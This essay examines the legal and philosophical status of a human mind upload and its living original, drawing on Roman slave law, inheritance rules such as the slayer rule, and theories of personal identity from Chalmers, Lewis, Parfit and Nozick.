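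The owner's power is another reason to call it bondage. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin discuss *Upload*, a television comedy in which the company Horizen runs a digital afterlife. Uploads can't legally work, sign contracts or earn money, and Horizen owns whatever they create, including pranks and golf shots. The living customer who pays for an upload can have him frozen, altered or deleted. Marinotti and Lubin call this a virtual form of servitude.

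In *Upload*, Nathan accepts Horizen's terms while dying on a hospital gurney. JURIST's commentators argue that current California law would uphold them. A take-it-or-leave-it contract fails there only if bargaining power was unequal and the terms are also overly harsh or one-sided. The courts in *Upload* don't regard uploads as legal persons, so they wouldn't count harsh treatment of one as a reason to strike the contract down. Uploads also have no remedy if Horizen breaks its own terms. Nathan at least expected to live under the contract he accepted, whereas Dave expects to go home as BioDave.

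The objection seems right when the lender also controls the computer, because he can then set the copy's hours, upkeep and interest, and delete the copy for complaining. If DigiDave could work for anyone and owed the money to an ordinary bank, his debt would be more like a mortgage, though he still wouldn't have agreed to it. BioDave wanted a copy, so the fairest arrangement is for him to pay for making one and charge DigiDave only for what DigiDave later asks for.

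### Freedom under a will

A court might protect a promise of freedom to DigiDave even if it regarded him as property. Roman courts did this for slaves. According to *Fragments of the Rules of Domitius Ulpianus*, a short handbook of Roman law, a slave whose master's will freed him on a condition belonged to the heir until he met the condition, and then became free at once. If the heir sold him, the condition still applied, so a slave who had to pay for his freedom could pay the buyer. If the heir stopped him from meeting the condition, he became free as though he had met it.

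Roman jurists held that if an heir refused the slave's money, or kept him from making a journey that the will required, the slave became free immediately. If the will required a year's service, days when the slave was ill counted towards it, but days when he had run away didn't. The heir could stop a slave from earning his price elsewhere, because the heir was entitled to his labour. When one slave handed over wages worth more than his price and claimed to be free, the jurists decided that the money was due to the heir for the slave's labour and didn't pay for his freedom. DigiDave should therefore ask for terms saying that his earnings count towards his price, and that any time he spends paused by BioDave counts as service.

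Suppose BioDave's will frees DigiDave once he finishes the canal book, and Ruth, who inherits the computer, refuses to run him. Under the Roman rule he would be free immediately. But freedom would do him little good while he was switched off, so he would also need money for running time and somebody to start him.

Roman masters could free a slave directly in the will or tell someone else to free him, and *The Roman Law of Slavery* says the second method required that person to carry out the release. DigiDave would need something like the second method, because a will can't move a program to another computer. Roman officials could treat the slave as free if the heir hid to avoid releasing him, and DigiDave would want a court with the same power in case the trustee went missing.

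These rules protected slaves from heirs much better than from masters. Ulpianus explains that a master who had granted freedom in his will could revoke it in the same manner. Even under such rules, DigiDave would have to worry that BioDave might later sign a different will.

### When the copy gains from a death

If DigiDave believes that he will take BioDave's place, he has a reason to want BioDave dead. In the earlier example, the place was worth 100 to DigiDave on the day he got it, but only 41 when BioDave was 45 and had 30 years to live. If DigiDave also thinks there is an even chance that BioDave will change his mind before he dies, the place is worth about 21. If BioDave died tonight with the present will in force, it would be worth 100.

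DigiDave gains 79 from an early death in this case. If a trustee made the promise certain, he would gain only 59, because he would no longer need to act before BioDave changed the will. Without a will in his favour, he would gain nothing from the inheritance. BioDave is therefore in most danger when he has made a valuable promise that he can still withdraw. DigiDave may also have the means to harm him, since he might manage BioDave's prescriptions or be responsible for calling an ambulance.

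Many legal systems bar killers from inheriting from their victims, which American lawyers call the slayer rule. Courts commonly treat the killer as if he had died first, so the property goes to the next person in line. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889, a grandson poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing his will. The statutes on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let the grandson profit from his crime. *The Civil Law*, a translation of Roman legal texts, includes a related decree by the emperor Hadrian. If an heir kept away the person sent for to write or change a will, he lost his claim and the treasury took the estate. DigiDave could similarly stop BioDave from changing his will by deleting one of his emails to his lawyer.

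The slayer rule would take the house away from DigiDave if he murdered BioDave, but if he mainly wanted to escape BioDave, he might still think the killing worthwhile. The rule would also be hard to apply to someone with duplicates. One copy could kill BioDave, and another who knew nothing about it could inherit. Or DigiDave could kill him and then restore himself from a save made before he thought of it, leaving an heir who sincerely believed he was innocent. In Extropy, Hanson considered holding all copies responsible for what any one of them did, and letting copy families insure themselves against fines. Copies would then have a reason to watch one another, but the law would also punish some copies that had done nothing wrong.

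Roman law dealt with the danger savagely. If someone killed a master violently, a senate decree required the authorities to torture the slaves who had been under the same roof and punish those who hadn't tried to save him. Nobody could open the will until this was over. The senate wanted to question the slaves before the will could free any of them, and to stop an heir from taking over the estate and concealing their guilt. A slave who voluntarily exposed the murderer could win his freedom.

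A trustee could impose the same delay without the torture. He might withhold the house and DigiDave's release until a coroner had ruled on BioDave's death, so an innocent DigiDave would wait only a few months. He could also make the prize grow fast enough to offset DigiDave's impatience, like the fund BioDave might set aside for him. DigiDave would then have no reason to hurry, if he trusted the trustee.

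George Washington's will of 1799 shows how dangerous it can be to tie people's freedom to a death. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Adams Family Correspondence, volume 14*, he freed one man at once and left another 123 people to go free when his wife Martha died. He explained that many had married slaves who belonged to her first husband's estate, and that freeing them in her lifetime would cause painful separations. He ordered his executors to free them without delay when the time came and, according to Mount Vernon, the museum at his former estate, forbade selling any of them out of Virginia. These clauses restrained the executors, but nothing in the arrangement protected Martha from the people her death would free. Rumours spread about a suspicious fire, and according to Mount Vernon, she feared for her life and freed them all on January 1, 1801.

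BioDave could avoid her position by freeing DigiDave on a fixed date, perhaps after ten years' service, so that DigiDave would get only the house when BioDave died. DigiDave would then gain no more from BioDave's death than an ordinary heir such as Ruth already does.

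## Is the copy the same person while the original is alive?

Ruth could inherit the house without claiming to be the man who left it to her, but DigiDave might claim to be that man. He remembers choosing the house and paying for it, and he could tell BioDave that he already has Dave's place, so nobody can promise it to him. If he is right, BioDave has been paying him with property that DigiDave already owned. If he is wrong, he is a new person with another man's memories, and whatever BioDave gives him is a wage or a gift. They could have this quarrel at any time during the 35-year overlap when both exist.

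### Why they can't both be Dave

Chalmers argues from nondestructive uploading to a gloomy conclusion about uploading in general:

1. If the scan leaves the brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the scan leaves the brain intact, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.

Premise 2 is plausible because the program has the same memories and runs on the same computer whether or not BioDave is alive. Some philosophers reject it because they think a person survives as whoever continues him most closely, so a rival's death can affect whether the copy is him. Their objection matters only after BioDave dies, because only premise 1 is relevant while he is alive.

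In support of premise 1, Chalmers suggests that BioDave has a claim to Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave. This is rather weak evidence, because people could favor BioDave without deciding who Dave was. A court might leave BioDave in the house because he already lives there, and Dave's friends might prefer someone they can meet in person.

Logic gives premise 1 better support. Identity is transitive, so if BioDave is Dave and Dave is DigiDave, then BioDave is DigiDave. But at noon on the day after the scan, BioDave has a toothache and DigiDave doesn't. One person can't both have a toothache and not have it at the same moment, so at most one of them is Dave. BioDave has both Dave's memories and his brain, and as Chalmers remarks, it is hard to deny that he is at least as good a candidate as DigiDave. So if only one of them is Dave, it is BioDave.

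A time traveller who goes back ten years and meets his younger self is one man in two places at once, even if only the older one has a toothache. The older man used to be the younger one, so the toothache comes later in his own life, even though the two meet at the same clock time. BioDave and DigiDave aren't related in this way, because neither has had the other's experiences since the copying, and neither ever will.

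DigiDave's claim to be the same person as the original is no stronger before the two diverge. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, imagines a thousand replicas waking at the same instant in identical rooms. For a moment their minds don't differ at all, but there are still a thousand of them. Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, imagines linking two brains so that one person has exactly the other's thoughts and sensations. If one looks at a flower, both see it in the same way, but each person has a separate experience of seeing it.

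If exactly one man went into the scanner, and being Dave means being numerically identical with him, then either only BioDave is Dave or neither BioDave nor the copy is. Any other answer requires denying that there was only one man or using a looser relation than numerical identity.

### Only the man with the brain

On the biological view, a person lasts as long as his body, or at least his brain, stays alive. BioDave is therefore Dave, just as he would have been if the scanner had broken down. This is the view's main appeal, since the scan did no more to BioDave than an X-ray would, and it would be strange if a file in another building could stop him from being Dave. The view also makes the bargain easy to judge, since DigiDave was never Dave and the house is BioDave's.

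Walker thinks this gives the body too much importance. In his thought experiment, aliens who can see the future tell you that within twelve hours a stroke will destroy many of your memories and impair your intelligence. They can make a replica of you without the bad arteries, but only one of the two bodies may survive. Most people Walker has asked would save the replica. He stipulates that you are choosing selfishly and that you would rather live on after the stroke than die if there were no replica. He argues that if you still choose the replica, you must think you will survive as the replica.

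He also imagines learning that aliens replace everyone's body with an exact duplicate every night to protect us from deadly radiation. On the biological view, each of us would then be less than a day old, yet hardly anyone who learned this would disown their children or give up their driving licence.

These are good reasons to think a replica can sometimes be enough. But Walker asked people informally, and he admits that not every defender of the bodily view will be convinced. Besides, each story leaves only one survivor. Someone could prefer the replica to a ruined brain and still think BioDave, whose brain is healthy, has a better claim than DigiDave.

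Walker also argues that under a law based on the bodily view, a murderer could have a machine destroy his body and build a replica, which would go free because it didn't exist at the time of the crime. A legislature could prevent this by holding replicas responsible for what their originals did, without deciding whether they were the same person. The problem is smaller in Dave's case because BioDave could still be arrested.

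Chalmers further challenges the biological view with a case of gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that work the same way. After 100 months, he has no neurons left. It is hard to believe that any single operation ended him, and if none did, he is still there at the end. Someone who replies that Dave faded away gradually would have to explain why the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains isn't slowly killing us too.

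If Chalmers is right, Dave can survive without neurons. This is weaker support than it seems for the claim that DigiDave is Dave, because no series of partly replaced brains connects the two. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that a person may survive a change of material only because of these intermediate stages.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject that reply. They compare slow replacement with replacing every neuron at once, and then with scanning a frozen brain and building the same artificial brain elsewhere. They find no step at which identity could be lost. They also note that gradual replacement needn't destroy the original, so the possibility that the original survives is no reason to distrust scanning in particular. But they set aside cases in which the original does survive, such as Dave's.

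### Neither of them

Many people would say that DigiDave is Dave because he has Dave's memories, intentions and character, and has them because Dave did. The philosopher Olson explains that if psychological continuity is what makes a person continue to exist, the person in the computer would be you. But BioDave is psychologically continuous with Dave too. Some defenders of the psychological view therefore add a no-branching clause, under which a person survives as someone psychologically continuous with him only if there is just one such person. After the scan there are two, so on this view neither is Dave, and Dave stopped existing in the scanner at the age of 40.

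The clause has a respectable reason behind it, since BioDave and DigiDave are equally good candidates on psychological grounds alone on the first morning, and choosing between them would be arbitrary. Walker compares such a choice to drawing numbers from a hat to decide which of several identical replicas is really him. Breaking the tie by pointing to BioDave's brain would bring back the biological view. Someone who accepts the clause can still agree that a single replica would have been the original, so Walker isn't quite right to suspect that anyone who says none of the replicas is the original secretly holds the bodily view.

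But the clause has consequences that are very hard to accept. Suppose the technicians store the scan and start the program only when BioDave is 45. Dave may have ended when the scan finished, or he may have lived for another five years and ended when someone started the program. BioDave felt nothing either way. If the program crashed after one second, we would also have to decide whether such a brief rival was enough to end Dave.

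The clause also implies that Dave died because both DigiDave and BioDave woke up. Yet he would have survived as DigiDave if the scan had destroyed his brain, or as BioDave if the scan had failed.

If Dave did die in the scanner, BioDave has no better claim to the house than DigiDave does, and the place BioDave has been promising to DigiDave belonged to Dave rather than to him.

### Two men in one body

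David Lewis's theory avoids this death because it implies that two men went into the scanner. On his view, a person is a long series of momentary stages held together by psychological links. One person consists of the stages before the scan and the later biological stages, and the other consists of the same early stages and the later digital ones. They share their early stages as two roads may share a bridge. Everyone who met Dave at 30 counted one man, just as someone standing on the bridge would naturally count one road.

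Transitivity is then not a problem. The stages in *A* and *B* belong to one person, and the stages in *A* and *D* belong to another, but no person includes stages from both *B* and *D*. BioDave and DigiDave were always two people, even when they shared a body.

This result is attractive because nobody dies in the scanner and both men are right when they say "I bought this house". It would also change the quarrel over the paper Dave signed. DigiDave couldn't complain that somebody else had promised his services, since he was one of two people who signed with the same hand, but he could point out that he had owned the house for as long as BioDave had.

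Many people find it incredible that the number of people at Dave's thirtieth birthday party could depend on a scan ten years later. If he had cancelled the appointment, there would only ever have been one of him. Lewis's defenders can reply that later events often affect how we describe earlier ones, as when a book becomes an author's first novel only once he writes another. But this is easier to accept about a label than about how many people are in a room.

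Lewis's view also makes deletion look worse. If BioDave deletes DigiDave a week after the scan, one of the two people who planned it dies at 40. Neither could have prepared by working out which one he was, because they shared every thought until the scan.

### Surviving as both

Others hold that there is one Dave but don't ask which of the two men he is. The standard example of fission involves the two halves of a brain. Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere to treat epilepsy and, as Wiley and Koene note, the doctors and family still say that the patient survived. Now suppose surgeons could move each hemisphere into a separate body and both kept working. If one of the resulting people had died on the operating table, the other would have counted as a survivor. It seems odd to count him as anything less just because both operations succeeded.

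Parfit responded that the original person is identical with neither of the resulting people but stands in relation R to both, and that this relation, not identity, is what matters. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply to his argument, since Dave could survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to both. But he admits it raises an uncomfortable question about whether DigiDave has the same rights as BioDave. If Dave survives equally as both, it is hard to see why one should spend his life serving the other.

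Defenders of branching identity are less willing to give up the word "identity". They are mainly interested in whether consciousness continues, and they propose that it does in any being with at least half of the earlier person's psychological structure. They choose half because people remain conscious with one hemisphere. After a perfect scan of Dave, the original (BioDave) and the copy (DigiDave) both have all of his psychological structure. On this view, each continues Dave's consciousness, and they lead separate lives from then on.

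Their best argument is that whether consciousness continues in one body shouldn't depend on what happens to another. Starting a program doesn't end BioDave, and BioDave's health doesn't affect DigiDave's status. They also cite operations that cut most of the connections between the brain's hemispheres. They believe these operations leave two conscious selves, each continuous with the patient before surgery. But even if these patients have two streams of consciousness, a further argument is needed to show that each stream continues the earlier one.

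The theory also gives up numerical identity, since nothing can be numerically identical with two different things. That leaves it unclear what the theory adds to Parfit's account. Suppose also that one copy has half of Dave's psychology, enough to meet the theory's threshold, and somebody makes a second copy with half of the first copy's psychology. The second copy has only a quarter of Dave's, which is below the threshold. Consciousness would then continue from Dave to the first copy, and from the first copy to the second, but not from Dave to the second. It is hard to understand how a stream of consciousness could do that.

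Branching identity can also lead to unwelcome advice for BioDave. The conclusion of one argument for it is that people who want to live longer should choose destructive uploading, because leaving the brain alone creates a branch, in this case BioDave, that will age and die as before.

### Is an upload beside a living brain really a case of fission?

Nondestructive uploading differs from surgery that gives each of two people half a brain, because BioDave, the original, keeps his whole brain and DigiDave, the copy, gets none of it. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, remarks that nondestructive uploading is arguably "duplication" rather than uploading.

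Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, describe a clearer case of fission, in which people reproduce by dividing into two and both halves have psychological and physical continuity with the earlier person. They suggest that the language of such a world would have ways to talk about someone who used to be one person and is now two. DigiDave's claim to be the same person is weaker than that of either half because he has only psychological continuity.

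The difference between fission and scanning looks smaller if we move from one to the other gradually. Suppose surgeons divide Dave's brain and complete each half with a digital version of the missing one. The result is two people, each with half of the old neurons, which is surely fission if anything is. The split could instead be 60% and 40%, then 90% and 10%, then 99% and 1%, and finally 100% and 0%, which is Dave's scan. If the digital parts work perfectly, the two minds start out exactly alike in every case. It is hard to believe that 1% of a brain could determine whether someone continues Dave's life or merely imitates it.

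But a biological theorist needn't accept that any single step makes the whole difference. Losing one hair doesn't make a man bald, but losing enough of them does. Similarly, the theorist can say that the claim to be a continuation of Dave weakens as the share of old brain shrinks, until no claim is left.

Whether the scan is a fair case of fission therefore depends on one's theory of identity. If only psychology carries a person forward, it doesn't matter that BioDave kept the brain. But if the brain also counts, BioDave has everything DigiDave has plus Dave's brain, so fission can't show a biological theorist that DigiDave is an equal continuation of Dave. Fission fits much better if DigiDave later copies himself, because neither of the resulting programs would have the original brain.

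Someone unsure which theory is right should still favour BioDave during the overlap. He has a better claim than DigiDave under several of the theories discussed here, and an equal claim under the rest.

### One play, many copies

Walker thinks that people who say DigiDave is Dave and people who deny it can both be right, because "the same person" is ambiguous. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* disappeared long ago, but the play survives in every printed copy. Walker suggests that a person can also be a type with many tokens. BioDave is the same type and the same token as Dave, while DigiDave is only the same type.

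This view would explain why people have mixed feelings about replicas. They are reluctant to let a machine destroy them on Earth and build a replica on Mars, because they would be sacrificing a token only to avoid three weeks in a spaceship. Many would make the same sacrifice to escape the stroke. The view also gives BioDave the better claim during the overlap, while leaving DigiDave some connection to Dave's life.

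A play is a poor model for a man, though, because the text of *Hamlet* stays fixed and Dave changes every day. If the type is Dave's exact psychology at 40, neither BioDave nor DigiDave still belongs to it a week after the scan. If the type is loose enough to allow for 35 years of change, it might also include two men who had less in common than brothers. Walker treats divergence as the less serious objection because it doesn't apply at the moment the replicas wake up, but it does apply over the 35 years that BioDave and DigiDave have ahead of them.

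Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. He adds that this conflicts with the leading theories of identity, which assume that a mind is a particular concrete thing. Whether or not he is right about uploading, the thing to worry about seems to be the instance rather than the abstract object, because instances get hungry, sign contracts and fear deletion. Deleting one instance would leave the abstract object intact, just as burning one copy of a novel leaves the novel intact, but that would be no comfort to the instance being deleted.

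Gäb has a different explanation of why such comfort fails. When he asks whether he will survive, he wants to know whether any later experiences will be his, and he thinks he can't learn this from facts about bodies, memories or patterns of information. His term for what he cares about is the "minimal self". BioDave and DigiDave both remember looking out through Dave's eyes, though only BioDave still does. Gäb thinks an upload could feel certain that it was him and still be wrong. BioDave's certainty isn't obviously any better, since Gäb admits that he doesn't know how his minimal self persists from one day to the next. If there is a fact about which of them has Dave's minimal self, neither can discover it by introspection.

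### What philosophers believe

In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view, on which identity depends on something beyond both body and psychology. According to Chalmers, their answers about teletransportation depended heavily on which view they held:

| View of identity | Survival | Death |
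|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | 38% | 31% |

The 2020 survey included a direct question about uploading. Of the roughly one thousand philosophers who answered, 27.5% thought or leaned towards thinking that a person survives when a digital emulation replaces their brain, and 54.2% that the person dies. Philosophers were less pessimistic about teletransportation, with 35.2% for survival and 40.1% for death. The organisers had invited a much broader group than in 2009, so these figures don't show that anyone had changed their mind.

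In the same survey, 43.7% favoured a psychological view of identity, many more than thought an uploaded person survives. Part of the gap may come from doubts about consciousness. Some future AI systems would be conscious according to 39.2% of respondents, while 26.8% rejected this. A philosopher who thinks computers are not conscious will probably answer that uploading is death, whatever their theory of identity.

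The survey question was about an emulation that replaces the brain, so there was only one candidate for being the original person. Presumably even fewer philosophers would say that DigiDave is Dave while BioDave is still alive.

### What other people believe

Ordinary people seem more willing to accept that one person can become two. Psychologists gave 1,525 participants stories about accidents that split somebody into two later people. In one study the participants divided compensation money between the two, and in another they judged competing claims to an inheritance. They also said who the original person was. Most relied on continuity of memory, personality and psychology, and gave some weight to the body and to social relations. Many said the original was both people at once.

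*Personal identity and persisting as many* (2018) reports a series of studies on whether people believe a person can be in only one place at a time. Participants consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once.

Calling both men Dave can't make BioDave and DigiDave numerically identical, no matter how many people do it. But people's answers do weaken one defence of the no-branching clause, that everybody takes it for granted when they talk about persons.

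The participants may also not have had numerical identity in mind. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022), in *One but not the same*, point out that "same person" and "different person" have several uses in ordinary English. A woman may say that her husband came back from the war a different person without meaning that another man returned in his place. *Folk concepts of person and identity* also questions whether such experiments can separate numerical identity from exact likeness. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* describes a related complaint by Starmans and Bloom, who think some of this research confuses being the same person with being similar.

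Asking about an inheritance is a better test of whether people consider the copy the same person, because resembling an heir doesn't entitle anyone to inherit. But someone who divides the money equally may only think it fair to treat two people alike when both remember earning it.

The answers are not obviously muddled. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* found no inconsistency in people's judgments across cases, and no sign that any of the factors it tested had influenced them. The best explanation was that people require very little to count a person as having survived. If their standard is that low, it isn't surprising that BioDave and DigiDave both meet it.

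What people want may also affect what they believe. Other researchers have found that people who are more anxious about death tend to judge uploading more favourably, and that exposure to science fiction makes people more accepting of it. These studies measured approval, not beliefs about identity, but such wishes probably have some influence on what people believe about survival. DigiDave stands to gain a house if he is Dave. At 45, BioDave would like DigiDave to be somebody else, with no claim on the house, but by 74 he may very much hope that DigiDave is Dave.

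## Can the copy become the original when the original dies?

When BioDave dies at 75, DigiDave loses his only rival. If BioDave was Dave because he had the better claim, DigiDave's claim is now the best one left, so he may seem to become Dave at that moment without anyone doing anything.

### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick's theory of identity, published in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), offers the best support for the idea that a copy can become the original when the original dies. The blog post *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010) reproduces Nozick's main cases.

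A continuer of Dave at 40 is a later being whose features causally depend on his. As with psychological continuity, a chance resemblance isn't enough. A later being is Dave only if it continues him closely enough and more closely than anything else that exists at the time, so if two continuers tie, neither is Dave.

Nozick doesn't say how to measure closeness. He thinks the body can matter a great deal, but he doesn't think a person always needs his old one. He believes that if your brain patterns were moved into a blank brain as you died, the person with the new brain could be you, even though no physical part of you was moved. If a program can be close enough too, DigiDave would have been Dave if the scan had destroyed Dave's brain.

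As it is, BioDave has Dave's brain as well as his memories, so on the day after the scan he is the closer of the two. Nozick reaches the same verdict about a man whose body technicians measure and duplicate. The man goes on living, and the duplicate is somebody else. (If only psychology counted, BioDave and DigiDave would tie and neither would be Dave.)

An old puzzle about a ship makes Nozick's theory attractive. Suppose Theseus replaces his ship's planks one by one, and a rival collects the old planks and reassembles them. Most people, if pressed, would say that the repaired ship is the original. But if Theseus had made no repairs, and the rival had taken the ship apart and rebuilt it, almost everyone would agree that the rebuilt ship was the original. The old planks seem to make up Theseus's ship only when they have no competitor. Harold Noonan (2003), in *Personal Identity*, rejects Nozick's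 theory but agrees that this case makes it plausible. The case gives less support to BioDave's promise, because if the repaired ship sank 35 years later, few people would say that the rebuilt one then became Theseus's ship.

Unlike ships, people also have opinions about what makes them who they are. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, explains that on Nozick's view each person partly decides how much his body, memories and other features count, and may change his mind. BioDave might decide that having Dave's body matters most, and DigiDave that it doesn't matter at all. Each would then be the closest continuer by his own measure. Dave's opinion on the morning of the scan seems a fairer standard, since both men started with it, but Dave could have settled the question in his own favour by deciding that bodies count. It would be strange if DigiDave could acquire another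 man's past by valuing the right things.

### How long can the old body linger?

Nozick considered a case similar to BioDave's death. Surgeons move half of an ill man's brain into a new body, and his whole psychology goes with it. If his old body had died at once, he would have survived in the new one. But the old body, with the other half of the brain, lives on for an hour, two days or two weeks, and during that time it is probably the closer continuer. Nozick found it unfair that a man should be "doomed by an echo of his former self". But if the man moves into the new body when the old one dies, somebody else must have been in it for the previous two weeks, and Nozick asks who that was and what happened to him.

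Nozick's judgment depended on how long the old body lasted. He thought the man could survive in the new body if the old one lingered for a minute, but not if it lingered for three years. In that case the man would die with the old body, because the duplicate "does not suddenly become the person after three years". Nozick gave no exact limit, but BioDave lasts 35 years, far longer than three. DigiDave also has a weaker claim to be the original than the man in the new body, who at least has half of the original brain.

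The theory gives different answers depending on how one follows a person through time. One method is to go from each moment to the next. Dave at 40 leads to BioDave at 41, then to BioDave at 42, and so on until his last moment at 75. DigiDave isn't even a distant continuer of BioDave at 75, because nothing in DigiDave grew out of BioDave's last 35 years. Nothing else continues him either, so on this method Dave dies at 75.

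Another method is to compare everybody who exists at a given time with Dave at 40. BioDave may be the closest while he lives, and DigiDave afterwards, as the promise requires. But Nozick noticed that this method lets a person's identity move back and forth between candidates. Suppose BioDave pauses DigiDave a week after the scan and restarts him 30 years later. DigiDave still has almost exactly the mind that Dave had at 40, while BioDave has forgotten much of what Dave knew and lost interest in canals. If psychology counts for enough, this method implies that BioDave stopped being Dave as he aged, and that DigiDave became Dave at some point while he was switched off.

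A compromise is to trace the person from moment to moment, but to return to the man before the operation and follow the other branch if the first one ends early. This suits a case where the old body lingers for an hour. Nozick described one version in which the person jumps to the new body when the old one dies, and another in which he was in the new body all along. Neither helps much after 35 years, because BioDave's branch didn't end early.

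Noonan describes a version of the theory that favours whichever continuer lasts longest, so a man can be the long-lived person in the new body even if the short-lived one was closer to him at first. If DigiDave runs for a thousand years after BioDave's death, he might turn out to have been Dave ever since the scan. BioDave would then have been wrong about who he was from the age of 40, though he could have been right if somebody had switched off the server sooner. DigiDave would still have to remain a close enough continuer throughout that time, which is doubtful.

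Nozick also held that an earlier and a later being are the same person only if the earlier one is the later one's closest *predecessor*. DigiDave fails this test an hour after BioDave's death, because his closest predecessor is the DigiDave of two hours earlier, not BioDave. Tracing his predecessors back leads to the younger DigiDave and then to Dave at 40, without passing through BioDave.

If the overlap is short, we might ignore it and treat the man in the new body after the overlap as the same person as the man before the operation. On this view he doesn't exist during the overlap, as a watch may not exist while it is in pieces for repair. Nozick saw that the man in the new body could then rob somebody during the overlap and argue that nobody can punish him later, because the person he is about to become didn't exist at the time. The view would also mean that Dave didn't exist between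 40 and 75, even though his wife saw him nearly every day during those years.

Nozick raised a further doubt that applies even if the original and the copy never overlap. If a teletransporter destroys your body as part of sending you elsewhere, many people would call this travel. But if the machine was only supposed to make a duplicate, and somebody happened to shoot you while it was working, your death may seem too accidental for you to continue as the duplicate. He left the question open. BioDave's heart attack came 35 years after the scan, so it has even less to do with the copying than the shooting does.

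### Becoming somebody else

A more basic difficulty doesn't depend on how long BioDave lives. Suppose he dies at noon, when DigiDave is halfway through a tax return. Before noon, DigiDave wasn't Dave, because BioDave was Dave and they were two people. The same person starts and finishes the return. So if DigiDave is Dave when he finishes it, he was already Dave when he started it, which contradicts the premise that he wasn't Dave before noon.

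Someone who wants to save the promise could deny that the same man finishes the return. Nozick's theory allows this because he treats a person as a series of momentary stages and asks which series each stage belongs to. The stages on the server before noon would belong to one person, and those after noon to Dave. But then BioDave's promise would mean that DigiDave dies when BioDave dies. The person who had worked on the server for 35 years would stop existing at noon, partway through the return, and Dave would take over his work.

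One could also say that identity is temporary, so that DigiDave is Dave after noon although he wasn't before. This brings back the toothache problem, because at 12:01 one man would have spent the whole morning doing a tax return and also spent it in hospital.

The promise that DigiDave will become Dave is harder to keep than it sounds. A prince can become king and still be himself because "king" is the name of a position. "Dave" is the name of a man, so DigiDave can't become Dave in the same way.

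BioDave might still choose to see DigiDave as the nearest thing to his own survival. Nozick recommended something like this to people who will split into two equally close continuers. They will have no closest continuer, but he thought they could see the two people "through Platonic glasses", as imperfect examples of what they hoped for. Parfit objected that this belief might be satisfying but was wishful thinking. Cooper defends the belief using Nozick's later theory of rational belief, which counts what a belief symbolizes for the believer as well as the evidence for it. This could explain why a dying BioDave would want to believe that DigiDave was about to become him, but it gives DigiDave, who has been working for that outcome, no reason to think it true.

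### Should BioDave's death matter to who DigiDave is?

Many philosophers object that Nozick's theory lets other people affect who somebody is. They hold the only *x* and *y* principle, which says that whether a later person is the same as an earlier one depends only on those two and the relations between them. By this principle, the original's death can't affect whether DigiDave is Dave.

Noonan defends the principle by showing what its opponents must accept. Suppose Dave's brain had failed during the scan. On Nozick's theory, if a program can be close enough, the person who woke on the server would have been Dave. Because BioDave lived, that person was somebody new. So a friend could tell DigiDave, "You're lucky that BioDave woke up, because otherwise you would never have existed." Yet the same program would have started in the same computer at the same moment, with the same memories. Noonan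 finds it absurd to congratulate anyone on this, and he considers the objection conclusive.

Nozick's theory escapes an older version of the objection. The philosopher David Wiggins complained that, under the theory, DigiDave could have been a different man, Dave, if BioDave had died. Nozick can answer that the server would have contained the same stages either way, but that they would have belonged to a different person if BioDave had died. Noonan points out that this answer commits Nozick to saying that DigiDave would then never have existed.

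Noonan states the principle more carefully in terms of events. If two events belong to one person's life, they would still belong to one person's life in any situation where everything in that life happened, whatever happened elsewhere. Dave's tenth birthday and the first tax return on the server would belong to one life if BioDave had died during the scan, so they also belong to one life if he survived.

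Nozick's defenders could reply that these wouldn't be the same events, because they would happen to different people. Noonan answers with the philosopher Peter Geach's distinction between real changes and "mere Cambridge changes". When Theaetetus grew taller than Socrates, Theaetetus really changed, but Socrates became the shorter man only because Theaetetus grew. DigiDave changes at noon only in the way that Socrates did. An engineer who examined the server would find nothing new, because what happened at noon was the original's death in the hospital. Noonan thinks we don't ordinarily treat a mere Cambridge change as enough to make an event a different event.

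The principle rules out a DigiDave who is not Dave in the morning but is Dave in the afternoon. It leaves open whether DigiDave is Dave at all. Someone who thinks a program could never be Dave can accept the principle and say that DigiDave never was. Someone who thinks the program would have been Dave if BioDave had died during the scan has to say that Dave's life also continues on the server if BioDave lives, which leads to Lewis's view that two men went into the scanner. Noonan accepts that consequence, though he admits it is counterintuitive.

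Nozick thought he had a clear counterexample. The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria and Germany. In his partly invented story, three of its twenty members keep meeting in Istanbul. In 1943 they hear that the others are dead and announce that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine others have been meeting in America all along, and admit they were mistaken. Whether the Istanbul group is the Vienna Circle seems to depend on what happened in America.

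Noonan replies that the philosophers in Istanbul claimed a name they turned out not to be entitled to. A variation on the story supports him. Suppose the American group had dissolved in 1950 and the three in Istanbul had then taken the name. They might have had a right to it, but they wouldn't have become the group that had spent ten years meeting in America.

Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, defends Nozick's theory against the suspicion that it makes "person" a merely practical notion, like a title. He argues that it is a genuine theory of what persons are, but an externalist one, on which facts outside a person help determine who he is. In his view, it solves a problem that no theory limited to internal facts can solve. External facts do settle some questions of this kind. For example, two banknotes can be alike in every detail, yet one is a forgery because of where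 it was printed.

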